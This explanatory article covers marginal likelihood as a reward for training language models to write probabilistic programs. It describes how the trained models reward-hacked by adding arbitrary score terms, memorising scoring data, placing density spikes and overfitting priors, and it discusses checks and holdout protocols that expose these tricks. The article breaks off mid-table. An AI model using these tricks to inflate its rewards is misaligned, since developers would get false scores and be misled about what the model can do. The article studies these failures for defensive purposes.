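# Marginal likelihood as a training reward: what it measures and how it can be gamed

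## Probabilistic programs, marginal likelihood and reinforcement learning

The marginal likelihood of a statistical model is the probability that the model assigns to a dataset before anyone has fitted it to that dataset. Statisticians also call it the Bayesian model evidence, and they use it to compare rival models of the same data. Because it scores a model with a single number, it can also serve as a training reward. A language model writes statistical models as short programs, other software computes each program's marginal likelihood, and training makes the language model more likely to write programs like those that score highly. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, ran such training, and within the first few steps some programs produced scores that no genuine model of the data could achieve.

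### Prior, likelihood, posterior and evidence

A Bayesian model describes data y in terms of unknown quantities θ, its parameters. The prior, p(θ), spreads probability over the values that θ might have before the data come in. The likelihood, p(y|θ), is the probability of seeing y if θ had one particular value. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, which is the distribution over θ in the light of the data:

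p(θ|y) = p(y|θ) p(θ) / Z(y)

The denominator is there to make the posterior sum to 1, and it is the marginal likelihood:

Z(y) = ∫ p(y|θ) p(θ) dθ

The integral Z(y) is the average probability of the data over values of θ drawn from the prior. A value of θ that fits the data very well therefore adds little to Z(y) if the prior makes that value rare. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, calls this effect an automatic Occam penalty.

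When the data can only take separate values, like heads and tails, Z(y) is an ordinary probability and cannot exceed 1. Continuous measurements are different. Any exact value has probability zero, so a model reports a density instead, meaning probability per unit of y. A density must integrate to 1 over all possible values, but at a single point it can be as large as you like. A length spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 metres has a density of 10 per metre. (Measured in centimetres, the same length has a density of 0.1 per centimetre, so the number depends on the units too.)

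In practice people work with logarithms, which turn long products of probabilities into sums. This avoids very small numbers. Any particular sequence of a thousand fair coin flips has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹, which is close to the smallest number a computer can store in the usual format. The unit of the natural logarithm is the nat, and an increase of one nat multiplies the probability by e, or about 2.72. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so a reward of +1 nat on coin flips proves that something is wrong. A positive reward on continuous data doesn't prove this, because it is the logarithm of a probability density, which can exceed 1 and depends on the units. For example, switching the length above from centimetres to metres adds 4.6 nats without any change to the model.

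### Three flips of a coin

Take a coin whose chance of heads, θ, is unknown, and let the prior be uniform, so that every bias between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. Flip it three times. A particular sequence with k heads has likelihood θᵏ(1−θ)³⁻ᵏ, and the integral has a simple answer:

Z = ∫₀¹ θᵏ(1−θ)³⁻ᵏ dθ = k! (3−k)! / 4!

For three heads this gives 6/24, or 1/4, and three tails get the same. For heads, heads, tails in that order it gives 2/24, or 1/12, and so do the other five mixed sequences. A quicker way to get these values is to note that a uniform prior makes every count of heads from zero to three equally likely, at 1/4 each. Only one sequence has three heads, so its probability is 1/4, while the three sequences with two heads split 1/4 equally, which gives 1/12 each.

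The obvious rival is a model that fixes the bias at one half. It has no unknowns, and it gives 1/8 to everything.

| Sequence | How many | Z, uniform prior | log Z (nats) | Z, fair coin | log Z (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads or all tails | 2 | 1/4 | −1.39 | 1/8 | −2.08 |
| Mixed | 6 | 1/12 | −2.48 | 1/8 | −2.08 |

On three heads, the uniform-prior model's log marginal likelihood is 0.69 nats higher than the fair-coin model's, which is a factor of two in marginal likelihood. On a mixed sequence of three flips, it is 0.41 nats lower. Z also normalizes the posterior, so after heads, heads, tails the posterior density is θ²(1−θ) divided by 1/12, or 12θ²(1−θ), with a mean of 0.6.

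The eight values for each model sum to 1. The uniform prior gives 2 × 1/4 + 6 × 1/12 = 1, and the fair coin gives 8 × 1/8 = 1. This sum is the total data mass, M (for continuous data, it is an integral over all possible y). A valid model has M = 1, because it has one unit of probability to divide among the datasets that could occur. Such a model is called normalised. It can raise its value for one sequence only by lowering its value for another. The comparison between models depends on that trade-off, and if a program avoids it, the number it returns is no longer a probability.

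### Models written as programs

Staton's *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning* defines probabilistic programming as writing statistical models by writing programs. Its example estimates the chance that the side leading a quick poll by 51 to 49 will win. The program draws a vote share uniformly between 0 and 1, draws 100 votes at that share, and returns the votes along with whether the share exceeds one half. After millions of runs, we discard those that don't reproduce the poll. The vote share exceeds one half in a fraction 0.58 of the remaining runs, which is the estimated chance of winning.

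The surviving runs are a sample from the posterior. The fraction that survives estimates the marginal likelihood, since it measures how often the model produces the data without conditioning. In a million runs of the uniform-prior coin, about 250,000 would come up three heads and about 83,000 would come up heads, heads, tails.

Throwing runs away is too wasteful for larger datasets, so practical systems keep every run and give it a weight. As Karwowski and colleagues describe it, a program keeps a running total of log-probability and has three main operations. Sampling draws an unknown quantity at random from a distribution. Observing takes a data value and a distribution, and adds the value's log-probability under that distribution to the total. Scoring adds any amount the program's author chooses.

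PyMC, a widely used Python library, expresses the coin model like this:

```python
with pm.Model() as coin:
    theta = pm.Uniform("theta", lower=0, upper=1)
    pm.Bernoulli("flips", p=theta, observed=[1, 1, 0])
```

The `theta` line samples. The `flips` line observes, because the keyword `observed` attaches data to it. If a run draws a bias of 0.7, the observation adds log 0.7 + log 0.7 + log 0.3, about −1.92 nats, for a likelihood of 0.147. A run that draws 0.2 gets a likelihood of 0.032. Averaged over all draws from the prior, the likelihood is 1/12. PyMC's internal calculation is slightly different. Abril-Pla, Andreani and colleagues (2023), in *PyMC*, describe the model's log-probability as a sum over all its variables, including the unobserved ones. Integrating the exponential of that sum over θ gives the same Z.

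The coin model does not need the third operation, which is written `pm.Potential` in PyMC and `target +=` in Stan, another popular modelling language. Such score terms have legitimate uses. A statistician may use one to encode expert knowledge that no built-in distribution expresses, and Stan users commonly write mixtures of distributions this way because the language has no built-in operator for them. But neither language checks that the added amount corresponds to a probability.

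### The training loop

Karwowski and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write PyMC programs. The model receives a written prompt with some data and writes a program. An inference engine, the software that averages over the prior, runs the program on data and returns an estimate of log Z(y), which is the reward. The training step then adjusts the model to make programs with high rewards more probable, and the cycle repeats. Their main task was the coin problem above, with three binary values for each prompt.

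The adjustment used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from Shao, Wang and colleagues' *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt, the language model produces a group of outputs, and GRPO compares each output's reward with the group's average. The difference, divided in the original version by the group's standard deviation, is the output's advantage. As *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) explains, GRPO raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. Proximal policy optimisation, an older method, needs a second neural network about as large as the language model to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory.

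Suppose four programs are scored on three coin flips, all heads. The fair coin earns −2.08 nats and the uniform prior −1.39. A third program, with a prior leaning towards heads (density 2θ), earns −0.92, and a fourth, leaning towards tails (density 2(1−θ)), earns −2.30. The average is −1.67, so without the division the advantages are −0.41, +0.28, +0.75 and −0.63. Training therefore makes the second and third programs more likely. All four must be scored on the same flips, because the reward also depends on the data. The uniform-prior program would earn 1.10 nats less on a mixed sequence, for example. Karwowski and colleagues used the same three values to score all 160 programs written for a prompt.

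When the reward arrives only at the end of an output, as it does here, GRPO gives every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the program the same advantage, so it doesn't single out the lines that earned the reward. GRPO also normally divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards when it calculates the advantage. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed dropping both this division and a correction for output length because they bias the optimisation. The advantage is then the reward minus the group mean, as Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026) write it in *Range-GRPO*. Karwowski and colleagues also left out the division, along with the usual penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the language model, so nothing in the objective kept the programs close to what the model wrote before training.

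### Why people want such a loop

Statistical modelling is slow, skilled work, and language models know a good deal about it but do it unreliably. Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic's *RefineStat* (2025) reports that language models asked directly for PyMC-style programs often return flawed ones, so it resamples parts of a program until statistical diagnostics improve. *Stochastic Summaries* (2026) instead describes a search that scores programs by their marginal likelihood and size. Murphy has a language model propose scientific models, such as rate laws for chemical reactions, and weights each proposal by its marginal likelihood.

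Neither RefineStat nor Murphy's system trains the language model. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026), by Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, treats discovery as Bayesian inference over programs and notes that discovery is limited by the language model's ability to suggest relevant structures. Reinforcement learning is a natural way to improve that ability, and the marginal likelihood is a natural reward because it needs no human grader or answer key.

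King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, argues that a system that only predicts is not yet doing science, because it need not form explanatory hypotheses or revise its concepts. People can also inspect an explicit model, which gives a safety motive for building one. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it, as a safer path than building autonomous agents. Karwowski and colleagues were funded by Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Under the proposal behind the programme, a verifier would check an AI system's behaviour against a world model and a safety specification, and give a quantitative guarantee. Staton, a co-author of the Karwowski paper, says that the world model should be interpretable and cover everything from physics to psychology, and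 that probabilistic programming languages are a good candidate for writing it. Staton also asks who would write it. A trained language model could, but the verifier's guarantee would then be only as reliable as the reward used to train that model.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is optimising a reward without achieving the goal that the reward was meant to represent. A coding system rewarded for passing tests may learn to recognise the test inputs and print the expected answers, so that the tests pass even though the software does not work. This can happen without ill intent, because it requires only a gap between what the designers measure and what they want, and enough optimisation to exploit that gap.

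The marginal likelihood can be gamed because the inference engine, though trustworthy, runs a program that the language model wrote, and that program determines what gets added to the total. If we replace the fourth program in the earlier example with one that reports +5 nats, which no normalised model of coin flips can do, the group average jumps to +0.15. The new program's advantage is +4.85, and the other three programs all fall below average, including the one that described the data best, so training makes the language model less likely to write them. In the original GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation keeps any single advantage below √G in a group of G programs, however large the reward. Without the division, the advantage grows with the size of the false report, and Karwowski and colleagues had to cap rewards at +20 nats to keep training stable.

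King argues that one advantage of science as a field for AI is that nature is honest. Experiments may be noisy, but the physical world is not trying to deceive the scientist. That remains true of the data in this loop, but it can't be assumed of the code that scores the data, because that code is being optimised. Search without training has the same problem, since keeping the best of many proposals favours any that inflate their scores. But search leaves the language model unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning changes it so that it writes more of these inflated programs.

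## What the marginal likelihood rewards in a model

False scores matter only if the true score would be worth optimising. We therefore assume for now that every program in the training loop is a valid model, meaning that its total probability over all possible datasets is 1. We then ask which models score highest and whether a statistician would want them. The argument that a statistician would is old and mostly sound, but it depends heavily on the prior, which is written here by a language model.

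### Flexibility has a price

If ten coin flips give nine heads in a particular order, a fair-coin model assigns that sequence a probability of 1/1024. A model with an unknown bias and a uniform prior assigns it 9! 1!/11!, or 1/110, which is about 9.3 times higher. For a sequence with five heads, the second model assigns 5! 5!/11!, or 1/2772, and the fair-coin model's probability is about 2.7 times higher.

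The second result is surprising because the unknown-bias model contains the fair coin as a special case. If we scored each model at its best-fitting parameter value, the unknown-bias model could never score lower, and on five heads the two would tie. It scores lower here because Z averages the likelihood over θ, and a uniform prior also puts probability on biases like 0.1 and 0.95, which make five heads very unlikely.

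Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, trace this argument to Harold Jeffreys in 1939 and credit David MacKay's papers of 1992 with developing it for machine learning. They give an approximation that separates fit from flexibility:

Z(y) ≈ likelihood at the best-fitting θ × (width of posterior / width of prior)

The Occam factor is the ratio of the posterior's width to the prior's. On nine heads, the best-fitting bias of 0.9 has a likelihood of 0.0387. The posterior is about 0.23 wide and the prior has width 1, so multiplying the likelihood by the Occam factor gives a marginal likelihood of about 0.009, or 1/110. For this model, the formula is exact if "width" means one divided by the height of the peak. On five heads, the Occam factor is 0.37, and the flexible model has no improvement in fit to offset it.

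The same arithmetic favours theories that make sharp predictions. In the early twentieth century, astronomers tried to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit with an undiscovered planet, orbital debris or a change to Newton's law of gravity. General relativity was consistent with the observed orbit and could have explained few others. Lotfi and colleagues cite a 1991 calculation by Jefferys and Berger that gave general relativity a significantly higher marginal likelihood than the alternatives.

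This is attractive in a training reward because nobody has to choose a complexity penalty by hand. But the penalty is for spread-out predictions, regardless of the program's length. Adding twenty variables that the data don't depend on leaves Z unchanged, because each variable's prior integrates to 1.

### Predicting one flip at a time

The rules of probability let us split log Z into a sum with one term for each data point:

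log Z(y) = log p(y₁) + log p(y₂|y₁) + … + log p(yₙ|y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each term is the log-probability that the model gives to the next data point after learning from the earlier ones. For the uniform-prior coin and the sequence heads, heads, tails, the successive predictions are 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4, and their product is 1/12, as before. For tails, heads, heads, they are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, which also multiply to 1/12. The model is therefore tested on each data point before learning from it, so a valid model that was fixed in advance can't earn a high score by fitting the data after seeing it.

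Many statisticians compare models by cross-validation instead, fitting a model to part of the data and testing it on the rest. *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* (Fong and Holmes, 2019) proves that log Z is itself a cross-validation score when the order of the data carries no information. For each p from 1 to n, the log-probability of each held-out point given the remaining data is averaged over every way of holding out p of the n points. The sum of these n averages is exactly log Z. For heads, heads, tails under the uniform prior, the average is −0.92 nats with one flip held out, −0.87 with two and −0.69 with all three. These add up to −2.48, the logarithm of 1/12.

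They also proved that, among continuous scoring rules that reward better predictions, only the log-probability gives a total that doesn't depend on how we order or group the data. But the cross-validation reading also shows a drawback, which is that some terms score predictions made from little or no data. When all n points are held out, the model has nothing to learn from, so that term tests only the prior. A tenth of the terms come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the available training data.

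### How close a model comes to the truth

The remaining argument concerns averages over many datasets. Suppose that nature generates datasets with true probabilities p\*(y), and that someone wrote the program before the data came in. The expected reward is

E[log Z(y)] = Σ p\*(y) log Z(y)

Add and subtract log p\*(y) inside the sum:

E[log Z(y)] = Σ p\*(y) log p\*(y) − Σ p\*(y) log [p\*(y)/Z(y)]

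The first sum depends only on nature. It is −H, where H is the entropy of the true distribution. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth to the model, which measures how much log-probability the model loses on average by not being the truth. (For continuous data, replace the sums with integrals.)

So far this is algebra, and it works for any positive function Z. Normalisation matters for the next step, which is to show that the KL divergence can't be negative. Since log x is never more than x − 1,

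Σ p\*(y) log [Z(y)/p\*(y)] ≤ Σ [Z(y) − p\*(y)] ≤ M − 1

The left-hand side is minus the divergence. If M = 1, the right-hand side is zero, so the divergence is at least zero, and it reaches zero only when Z matches p\* everywhere. The best possible program is then the true distribution itself. If M isn't 1, this guarantee disappears. Write Z(y) = M q(y), where q is normalised, and the expected reward becomes

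E[log Z(y)] = −H − KL(p\*‖q) + log M

A program can now collect log M nats without bringing q any closer to the truth.

In their coin task, Karwowski and colleagues draw a new bias uniformly between 0 and 1 for each prompt and then flip the coin three times, so the uniform-prior model is exactly right. Its expected reward is −1.94 nats, the highest possible for a valid program written without seeing the flips. (An author who has seen the flips can memorise them.) A model that assumes a fair coin has an expected reward of −2.08 nats, so its divergence from the true distribution is 0.14 nats. Because GRPO compares programs on the same flips, the entropy term cancels, and the average difference in reward between two valid programs is the difference in their divergence from the true distribution.

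This is the best reason to train on log Z. But it concerns Z(y), the probabilities a program assigns to whole datasets before learning from them, while a scientist usually wants to know how good the model is after it has learned.

### What a wide prior costs

Take measurements that follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean u and a standard deviation of 1. Give u a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation σ. When σ is large, the prior density near the data is proportional to 1/σ, so Z is too, and each tenfold widening costs log 10, or about 2.3 nats. With 20 measurements that average 1.0, the figures are:

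| Prior standard deviation | Posterior mean of u | Posterior standard deviation | Change in log Z (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.952 | 0.218 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.224 | −1.81 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.224 | −4.10 |
| 1000 | 1.000 | 0.224 | −6.41 |

The last three models predict the next measurement almost identically, but their rewards differ by up to 4.6 nats. In the extreme case of an improper prior, whose total mass is infinite, the scale of Z is arbitrary.

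The effect can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose that 100 such measurements average 0.3. That is three standard errors from zero, and a conventional significance test rejects u = 0 with a p-value of about 0.003. For σ = 1, the marginal likelihood of the model above, in which u is unknown, is about 8.6 times that of a model that fixes u at zero. For σ = 10 the two are nearly equal, and for σ = 100 the marginal likelihood of the model with u = 0 is about 11 times higher. In all three cases the posterior for u is centred near 0.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.1.

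This is the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, in which a significance test can firmly reject a hypothesis that the marginal likelihood supports. A larger sample doesn't necessarily remove the conflict. If σ stays at 1 and the average stays three standard errors from zero, a million measurements also give 11 to 1 for u = 0. The methods disagree because the significance test measures how badly zero fits, while the marginal likelihood compares zero with the whole spread of values under the prior. When σ = 100, most of those values predict the data far worse than zero does.

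Fong and Holmes found the same reversal in a regression. They generated 100 data points from a straight line with a slope of 0.5, then compared a model with a slope to one without. The model without a slope had a log Z of −158.82. The model with a slope had a log Z of −156.26 when the prior standard deviation on the slope was 1, but −160.81 when it was 100. The wider prior therefore made the true model score lower than the one without a slope.

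Lotfi and colleagues say this isn't a flaw in the score, because the marginal likelihood is meant to measure how probable the data were under the prior, and a vague prior makes them improbable. In their view, the mistake is using the number to answer a different question. For someone designing a reward, the consequence is the same either way. A program with five coefficients can gain around 23 nats by replacing priors of width 100 with priors of width 1, if the true values are small enough, while the difference between the right and the wrong coin model was 0.14 nats.

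### Evidence and prediction can disagree

A wide prior lowers the reward without making later predictions worse. The model with the higher marginal likelihood can even be the worse predictor, as in an example Lotfi and colleagues constructed. They generated 100 noisy points from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies, with smaller coefficients at higher frequencies. They then compared a nine-frequency model with a three-frequency model, giving every coefficient the same prior, with a standard deviation of 1. The nine-frequency model fitted the true curve much better, but its log marginal likelihood was 28.9, against 53.8 for the three-frequency model.

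The chain rule explains how this happens. With few data points the simpler model predicts better, and the early terms count as much as the late ones. After about 50 points the nine-frequency model predicts better, but it needs 297 points to make up for its worse early predictions. When Lotfi and colleagues gave the high frequencies suitably narrow priors, the nine-frequency model did well from the start.

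They also tested 25 neural network architectures on image classification. When the prior on the network's weights was narrow, architectures with a higher estimated marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate. With wider priors the correlation turned negative, even though the prior's width hardly affected accuracy. This result is harder to interpret than the wave result, because nobody can calculate Z exactly for such networks. They used the Laplace approximation, which fits a single bell curve around one peak of the posterior and penalises every additional parameter, so the approximation may explain some of the negative correlation.

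As a partial remedy, Lotfi and colleagues propose dropping the early terms. Their conditional log marginal likelihood is the log-probability of the later data given the first m − 1 points:

log p(yₘ, …, yₙ | y₁, …, yₘ₋₁) = log Z(y₁, …, yₙ) − log Z(y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

In the normal example, widening an already wide prior lowers both terms on the right by 2.3 nats, so the penalty cancels. On the wave data, when Lotfi and colleagues conditioned on 85 of the 100 points, the nine-frequency model scored 28.9 and the three-frequency model 11.45. Fong and Holmes had already proposed a similar score, which accumulates cross-validation results after a preparatory phase. In their regression, this score hardly changed when they widened the slope's prior, and it ranked the true line first at every width.

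The remedy also reduces the true model's advantage over a needlessly flexible one, as their results show. With the narrower prior, the full log Z was 1.54 nats higher for the true line than for an unnecessarily flexible quadratic. When Fong and Holmes set aside 10% of the data for preparation, the rescaled margin was 1.13 nats, and it fell to 0.38 with half set aside and 0.16 with 90%. The early predictions that make the score sensitive to the prior also produce most of the penalty for needless flexibility, so dropping them reduces both the sensitivity and the penalty.

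Kirsch (2023) replied in *Bayesian Model Selection* that the conditional score can also fail. Kirsch attributes bad predictions either to misspecification, meaning that no parameter value makes the model true, or to a prior that conflicts with the data. More data reduces the effect of the prior but doesn't fix misspecification. When the models with better priors are also more badly misspecified, a score that averages over early and middle predictions can pick the wrong model, even if it drops the first few terms. Kirsch demonstrated this on a simple binary regression task. A longer critique, *A Critical Exploration of "Bayesian Model Selection, Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization in Neural Networks"*, questions how well the conditional score applies to deep learning.

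Testing only on the last prediction is also an incomplete solution. *(This is not by Andrew)* (2017), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, recommends leave-one-out cross-validation over the marginal likelihood because vague priors cause problems for the latter. But Quentin Gronau and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers found that leave-one-out scores don't favour a simpler true model strongly enough. *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection* accepts this as a known limitation but objects that Gronau and Wagenmakers used the method in a way its proponents don't recommend.

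Much of this dispute depends on the prior being a default that somebody chose without much thought. In program synthesis the prior is part of the program, and a better prior earns a higher reward, which is arguably what we want. The danger then is that the prior itself can be overfitted. Lotfi and colleagues point out that if the search includes a prior concentrated on one overfitted solution, that model will have an excellent marginal likelihood but predict poorly. They showed this by training a neural network to set the centre of a prior over curves so as to maximise the marginal likelihood. Its predictions were confident and wrong outside the range of the training data. The conditional score doesn't prevent this overfitting, because optimising it still means fitting the points that were supposed to be held back.

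### Choosing and averaging programs

If several models are equally plausible before seeing the data, Bayes' rule makes the one with the largest Z the most probable. *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* (2026) still justifies model selection this way, and also recommends the marginal likelihood for averaging predictions across models. Researchers applied both ideas to programs well before language models could write them. In *Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling* (2019), Saad and colleagues defined small modelling languages for time series and tables of data. A probabilistic grammar gave each program a prior probability, and their algorithm sampled programs from the posterior. They proved that the algorithm converges under certain conditions. They used the sampled programs together to predict new data and to estimate the probability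 that a given pattern was present.

*Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) replaces the grammar with a language model. The user describes a problem in plain words, and the language model writes Stan programs for it, usually 1,024. The system runs inference on each program that compiles, then averages the answers, weighting each in proportion to its program's estimated marginal likelihood.

One test problem is to predict from 22 days of weather records whether it will rain the next day. Eight of the days were rainy, including the last three. Many of the programs treated the days as independent and predicted close to the base rate of 0.36. Others modelled the tendency of neighbouring days to match and predicted about 0.67. An unweighted average of all programs gave 0.573. The weighted average gave 0.793, with nearly all the weight on a single program that modelled dependence over several days.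 One invented day can't show which average was better. On a problem about the density of gold along a rod, the weighted average was clearly better, at least with 150 observations. On problems about opinion polls and city temperatures, Domke saw no obvious benefit.

On the polling problem too, one program out of 568 took essentially all the weight. Such concentrated weights are easy to get, because a lead of 5 nats already gives odds of 148 to 1. Reichelt, Ong and Rainforth (2024) explain why they deserve suspicion in *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support*. Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the candidates is true. When none is, the weights still tend to collapse onto one model, and a fresh sample of data can change which one. Their alternative, stacking, chooses the weights that give the combined prediction the highest log-probability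 on held-out data. By the same identity as above, this minimises the KL divergence from the truth to the combined prediction.

Domke also noticed that Stan can miscalculate the score of a legitimate program. If a programmer declares a standard normal variable and restricts it to positive values, Stan doesn't rescale the remaining half of the distribution. The program's total data mass is then 1/2, so its log marginal likelihood is 0.69 nats too low. Domke calls this error "safe" because it can only lower a score, but it probably gave some good programs too little weight.

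Other systems combine the marginal likelihood with other criteria. *Automated Model Discovery via Multi-modal & Multi-step Pipeline* (2025) roughly approximates it with the Bayesian information criterion, which is the best-fit log-likelihood minus half the number of parameters times the logarithm of the sample size. Because the marginal likelihood may not show how a model behaves outside the observed range, the pipeline adds a vision-language model's rating of how well each candidate fits and how well it should generalise.

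*Stochastic Summaries* looks for programs that generate tree-shaped data such as search queries. It gives each program P a score, where lower is better:

S(P) = −log Z(y) + log(program size) + termination penalty

Program size is the number of nodes in the syntax tree of the code that the search filled in. Only its logarithm enters the reward, so doubling the code lowers the reward by 0.69 nats, whatever the original length. This discourages padding that leaves Z unchanged, but a long program can easily score higher if it explains the data better. The termination penalty is for programs that sometimes run forever, whose probabilities over finite trees add up to less than 1. It is proportional to the fraction of trial runs that exhaust a fixed budget.

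The search accepts a worse program with a probability that shrinks as its score gets worse. At the end, it takes a shortlist, fits each program's parameters by maximum likelihood and picks the program that does best on separate validation data. On synthetic tasks that the modelling language could express directly, 100 training trees were often enough to recover the distribution that generated them almost exactly. When the language couldn't easily express the pattern, neural networks trained on the same trees did better. So the score can identify a good program if the search can produce one.

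### Training the author

Karwowski and colleagues distinguish reinforcement learning from systems like Domke's, which evaluate programs without adversarially optimising them. The difference matters even if every program is honest, because training carries a tendency to choose certain priors from one problem to the next.

The KL identity implies that successful training leads to programs that, for each prompt, give datasets the same probabilities as the training data do. If the training problems are representative, the language model learns useful background knowledge, such as realistic sizes for physical quantities. But if the slopes in the training problems all lie between −1 and 1, it earns reward by learning that slopes are small, and may then write overconfident priors for a problem with larger slopes. Prior widths can be worth several nats per parameter, so the language model could well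 learn them before it learns anything about the structure of the models.

Averaging also needs a variety of programs. Domke's analysis shows that the number of programs needed for a given accuracy grows sharply if the language model rarely writes the ones with the highest marginal likelihood. Training on log Z should make those programs more common on problems like the training problems, but it can also narrow the range of programs the model writes. A program suited to an unfamiliar dataset may then almost never appear. Domke suggests training a language model for this task as future work, and the reward would have to preserve some of the variety.

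*Stochastic Summaries* uses the marginal likelihood only to shortlist programs, then chooses among them using validation data. GRPO has no such final comparison and updates the language model on every score, including those of programs that nobody will ever use.

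## Choosing the data on which a model is scored

A marginal-likelihood reward favours the true distribution only if each program is normalised and its author wrote it without seeing the scoring data. A language model that has seen the data can copy them into a program that is still normalised and outscores every program written without seeing them.

### Memorised flips

Suppose the flips are heads, heads, tails, and the language model writes this:

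```python
with pm.Model() as memorised:
    pm.Bernoulli("flips", p=[1, 1, 0], observed=data["y"])
```

The program sets the chance of heads to 1 for the first two flips and to 0 for the third, so it gives the observed sequence probability 1 and the other seven sequences probability 0. Its total data mass is 1, so it is a valid model. Its reward is log 1, or 0 nats, the maximum for a normalised program on coin flips, compared with −2.48 nats for the uniform-prior program.

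An author who copies the flips every time gets an average reward of 0 nats, compared with −1.94 for the true distribution. The KL argument doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the program stays fixed while the data vary, and here the program changes with the data. If we treat the author and the program as one procedure, it assigns Z = 1 to all eight sequences, so its total mass is 8. Dividing these values by 8 gives the fair-coin distribution, and the formula for the expected reward gives −1.94 − 0.14 + log 8 = 0. We can't find the excess mass by examining one program at a time, because each program's eight values still sum to 1.

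Copying can also look like ordinary modelling. After seeing three heads, an author might give the coin's bias a Beta(100, 1) prior, which puts nearly all its probability near 1. The program looks like a model of a heavily weighted coin, and it scores −0.03 nats, against −1.39 for the uniform prior. A more cautious author who had seen heads, heads, tails could mix that memorised sequence and the uniform-prior model in equal parts. The mixture scores −0.61 nats on the memorised sequence and only 0.69 nats less than the uniform-prior model on any other.

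### Density spikes

Memorising continuous data raises the score more than memorising discrete data, because a log density can exceed 0 nats. A Gaussian with standard deviation s has a log density of −log s − 0.92 at its centre. If the centre is a memorised measurement and s is 0.001, the program scores about 6 nats, and each further tenfold narrowing adds 2.3. The program is still normalised, because the curve gets taller as it narrows. If the measurements follow a standard normal distribution, the true model scores −1.42 nats per measurement on average. Twenty memorised measurements with s = 0.001 score about 120 nats in total.

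We can restore the ceiling on the score by scoring probabilities instead of densities. If an instrument records to the nearest 0.001, the program should report the probability that a measurement falls within 0.0005 of the recorded value. That probability can't exceed 1, though a memorising program can still get close to it.

This correction matters even when the author hasn't seen the data, because some values are easy to guess. Many days in a rainfall record have exactly zero rain. A program that puts 30% of its probability into a Gaussian at zero with standard deviation 10⁻⁶ scores 11.7 nats on every dry day, including days the author hasn't seen. The same trick works at every integer when measurements are rounded to whole numbers.

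### Why Bayes' rule permits this

The word "prior" means that the distribution came before the data, but Bayes' rule can be applied in the same way to a prior written after the experiment.

A related problem in statistics is p-hacking, which means searching through noisy results and reporting a striking one as if it were the only one. Bayesian methods have a reputation for immunity to it. Giordano (2025), in *Of course Bayesian inference is susceptible to p-hacking*, traces this reputation to statements such as Kotzen's that only the likelihood of the actual outcome matters "once the priors are fixed". Giordano replies that a correct Bayesian analysis is immune, but so is a correct analysis with significance tests.

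In one of Giordano's examples, a dishonest research assistant runs one experiment after another until a result x lands within a small distance ε of 20, then hands over only that result. With a vague prior, the usual calculation concludes that the unknown quantity θ is about 20. But the assistant would have delivered a number near 20 whatever θ was. The correct likelihood must take the selection into account:

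p(x|θ, selection) = p(x|θ) / P(result within ε of 20 | θ) ≈ 1/(2ε)

The right-hand side doesn't contain θ, so the posterior is the same as the prior and the reported number is uninformative. The memorising author gets a similar result by manipulating the model, whereas the assistant manipulated the data. That author would have earned 0 nats whatever the flips were, so we learn nothing about the coin from that reward.

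Defenders of Bayesian immunity usually mean something narrower. Giordano quotes a 1963 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Savage, which argues that a researcher's rule for when to stop collecting data doesn't affect the conclusions. Their argument covers only rules that are sure to be satisfied eventually, assumes that the researcher reports all the data collected, and doesn't justify choosing the prior after seeing the data.

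### Scoring on data the author has not seen

The direct remedy is to keep the scoring data away from the program's author, and Karwowski and colleagues based their formal protocol on this idea. The author knows only the data interface (the names and types of the data variables) and submits a program that fits it. The evaluator scores the program on data from a holdout distribution that the author never sees. By the KL identity, the best strategy with a normalised program is then to describe that distribution accurately.

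Their safe modelling language guarantees normalisation for any interface and any holdout distribution, because a program's total mass doesn't depend on which data the evaluator draws. But the author may still have seen that data before writing the program. The language would accept the memorised-flips program, for example, because it observes each flip once, under a proper distribution with constant parameters.

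Their coin experiment did not follow this protocol. The reward was the log marginal likelihood of the training split, with nothing held back for scoring. Each program also received the flips when it ran, through an argument called `data`. In a setup like this, the language model can memorise the three flips by copying them into the code if the prompt prints them, but has to guess them if the prompt gives only the variable names. An auditor should therefore search the full text of the prompts for the scoring values.

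The experiment's main check could not have revealed copied flips, because it flagged only programs whose total mass differed from 1. Better evidence comes from a separate run, in which Karwowski and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.2, judge 9,203 programs. It gave none of them the label for programs that game the reward while remaining normalised. This suggests that blatant copying was rare or absent, though a judge could easily mistake a Beta(100, 1) prior for an honest opinion about the coin. Copying was also a poor way to cheat in these runs, because it could yield at most 0 nats, while score terms yielded up to the cap of +20.

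The choice of data changes the incentives. Suppose the author sees three heads from a coin whose bias came from a uniform distribution. We can score the program on those same flips, on three new flips of the same coin, or on one new flip after the program has learned from the original three. The scores in the last two columns are averages over the possible outcomes of the new flips.

| Prior on the bias | Same three flips (nats) | Three new flips (nats) | One new flip, after learning (nats) |
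|---|---|---|---|
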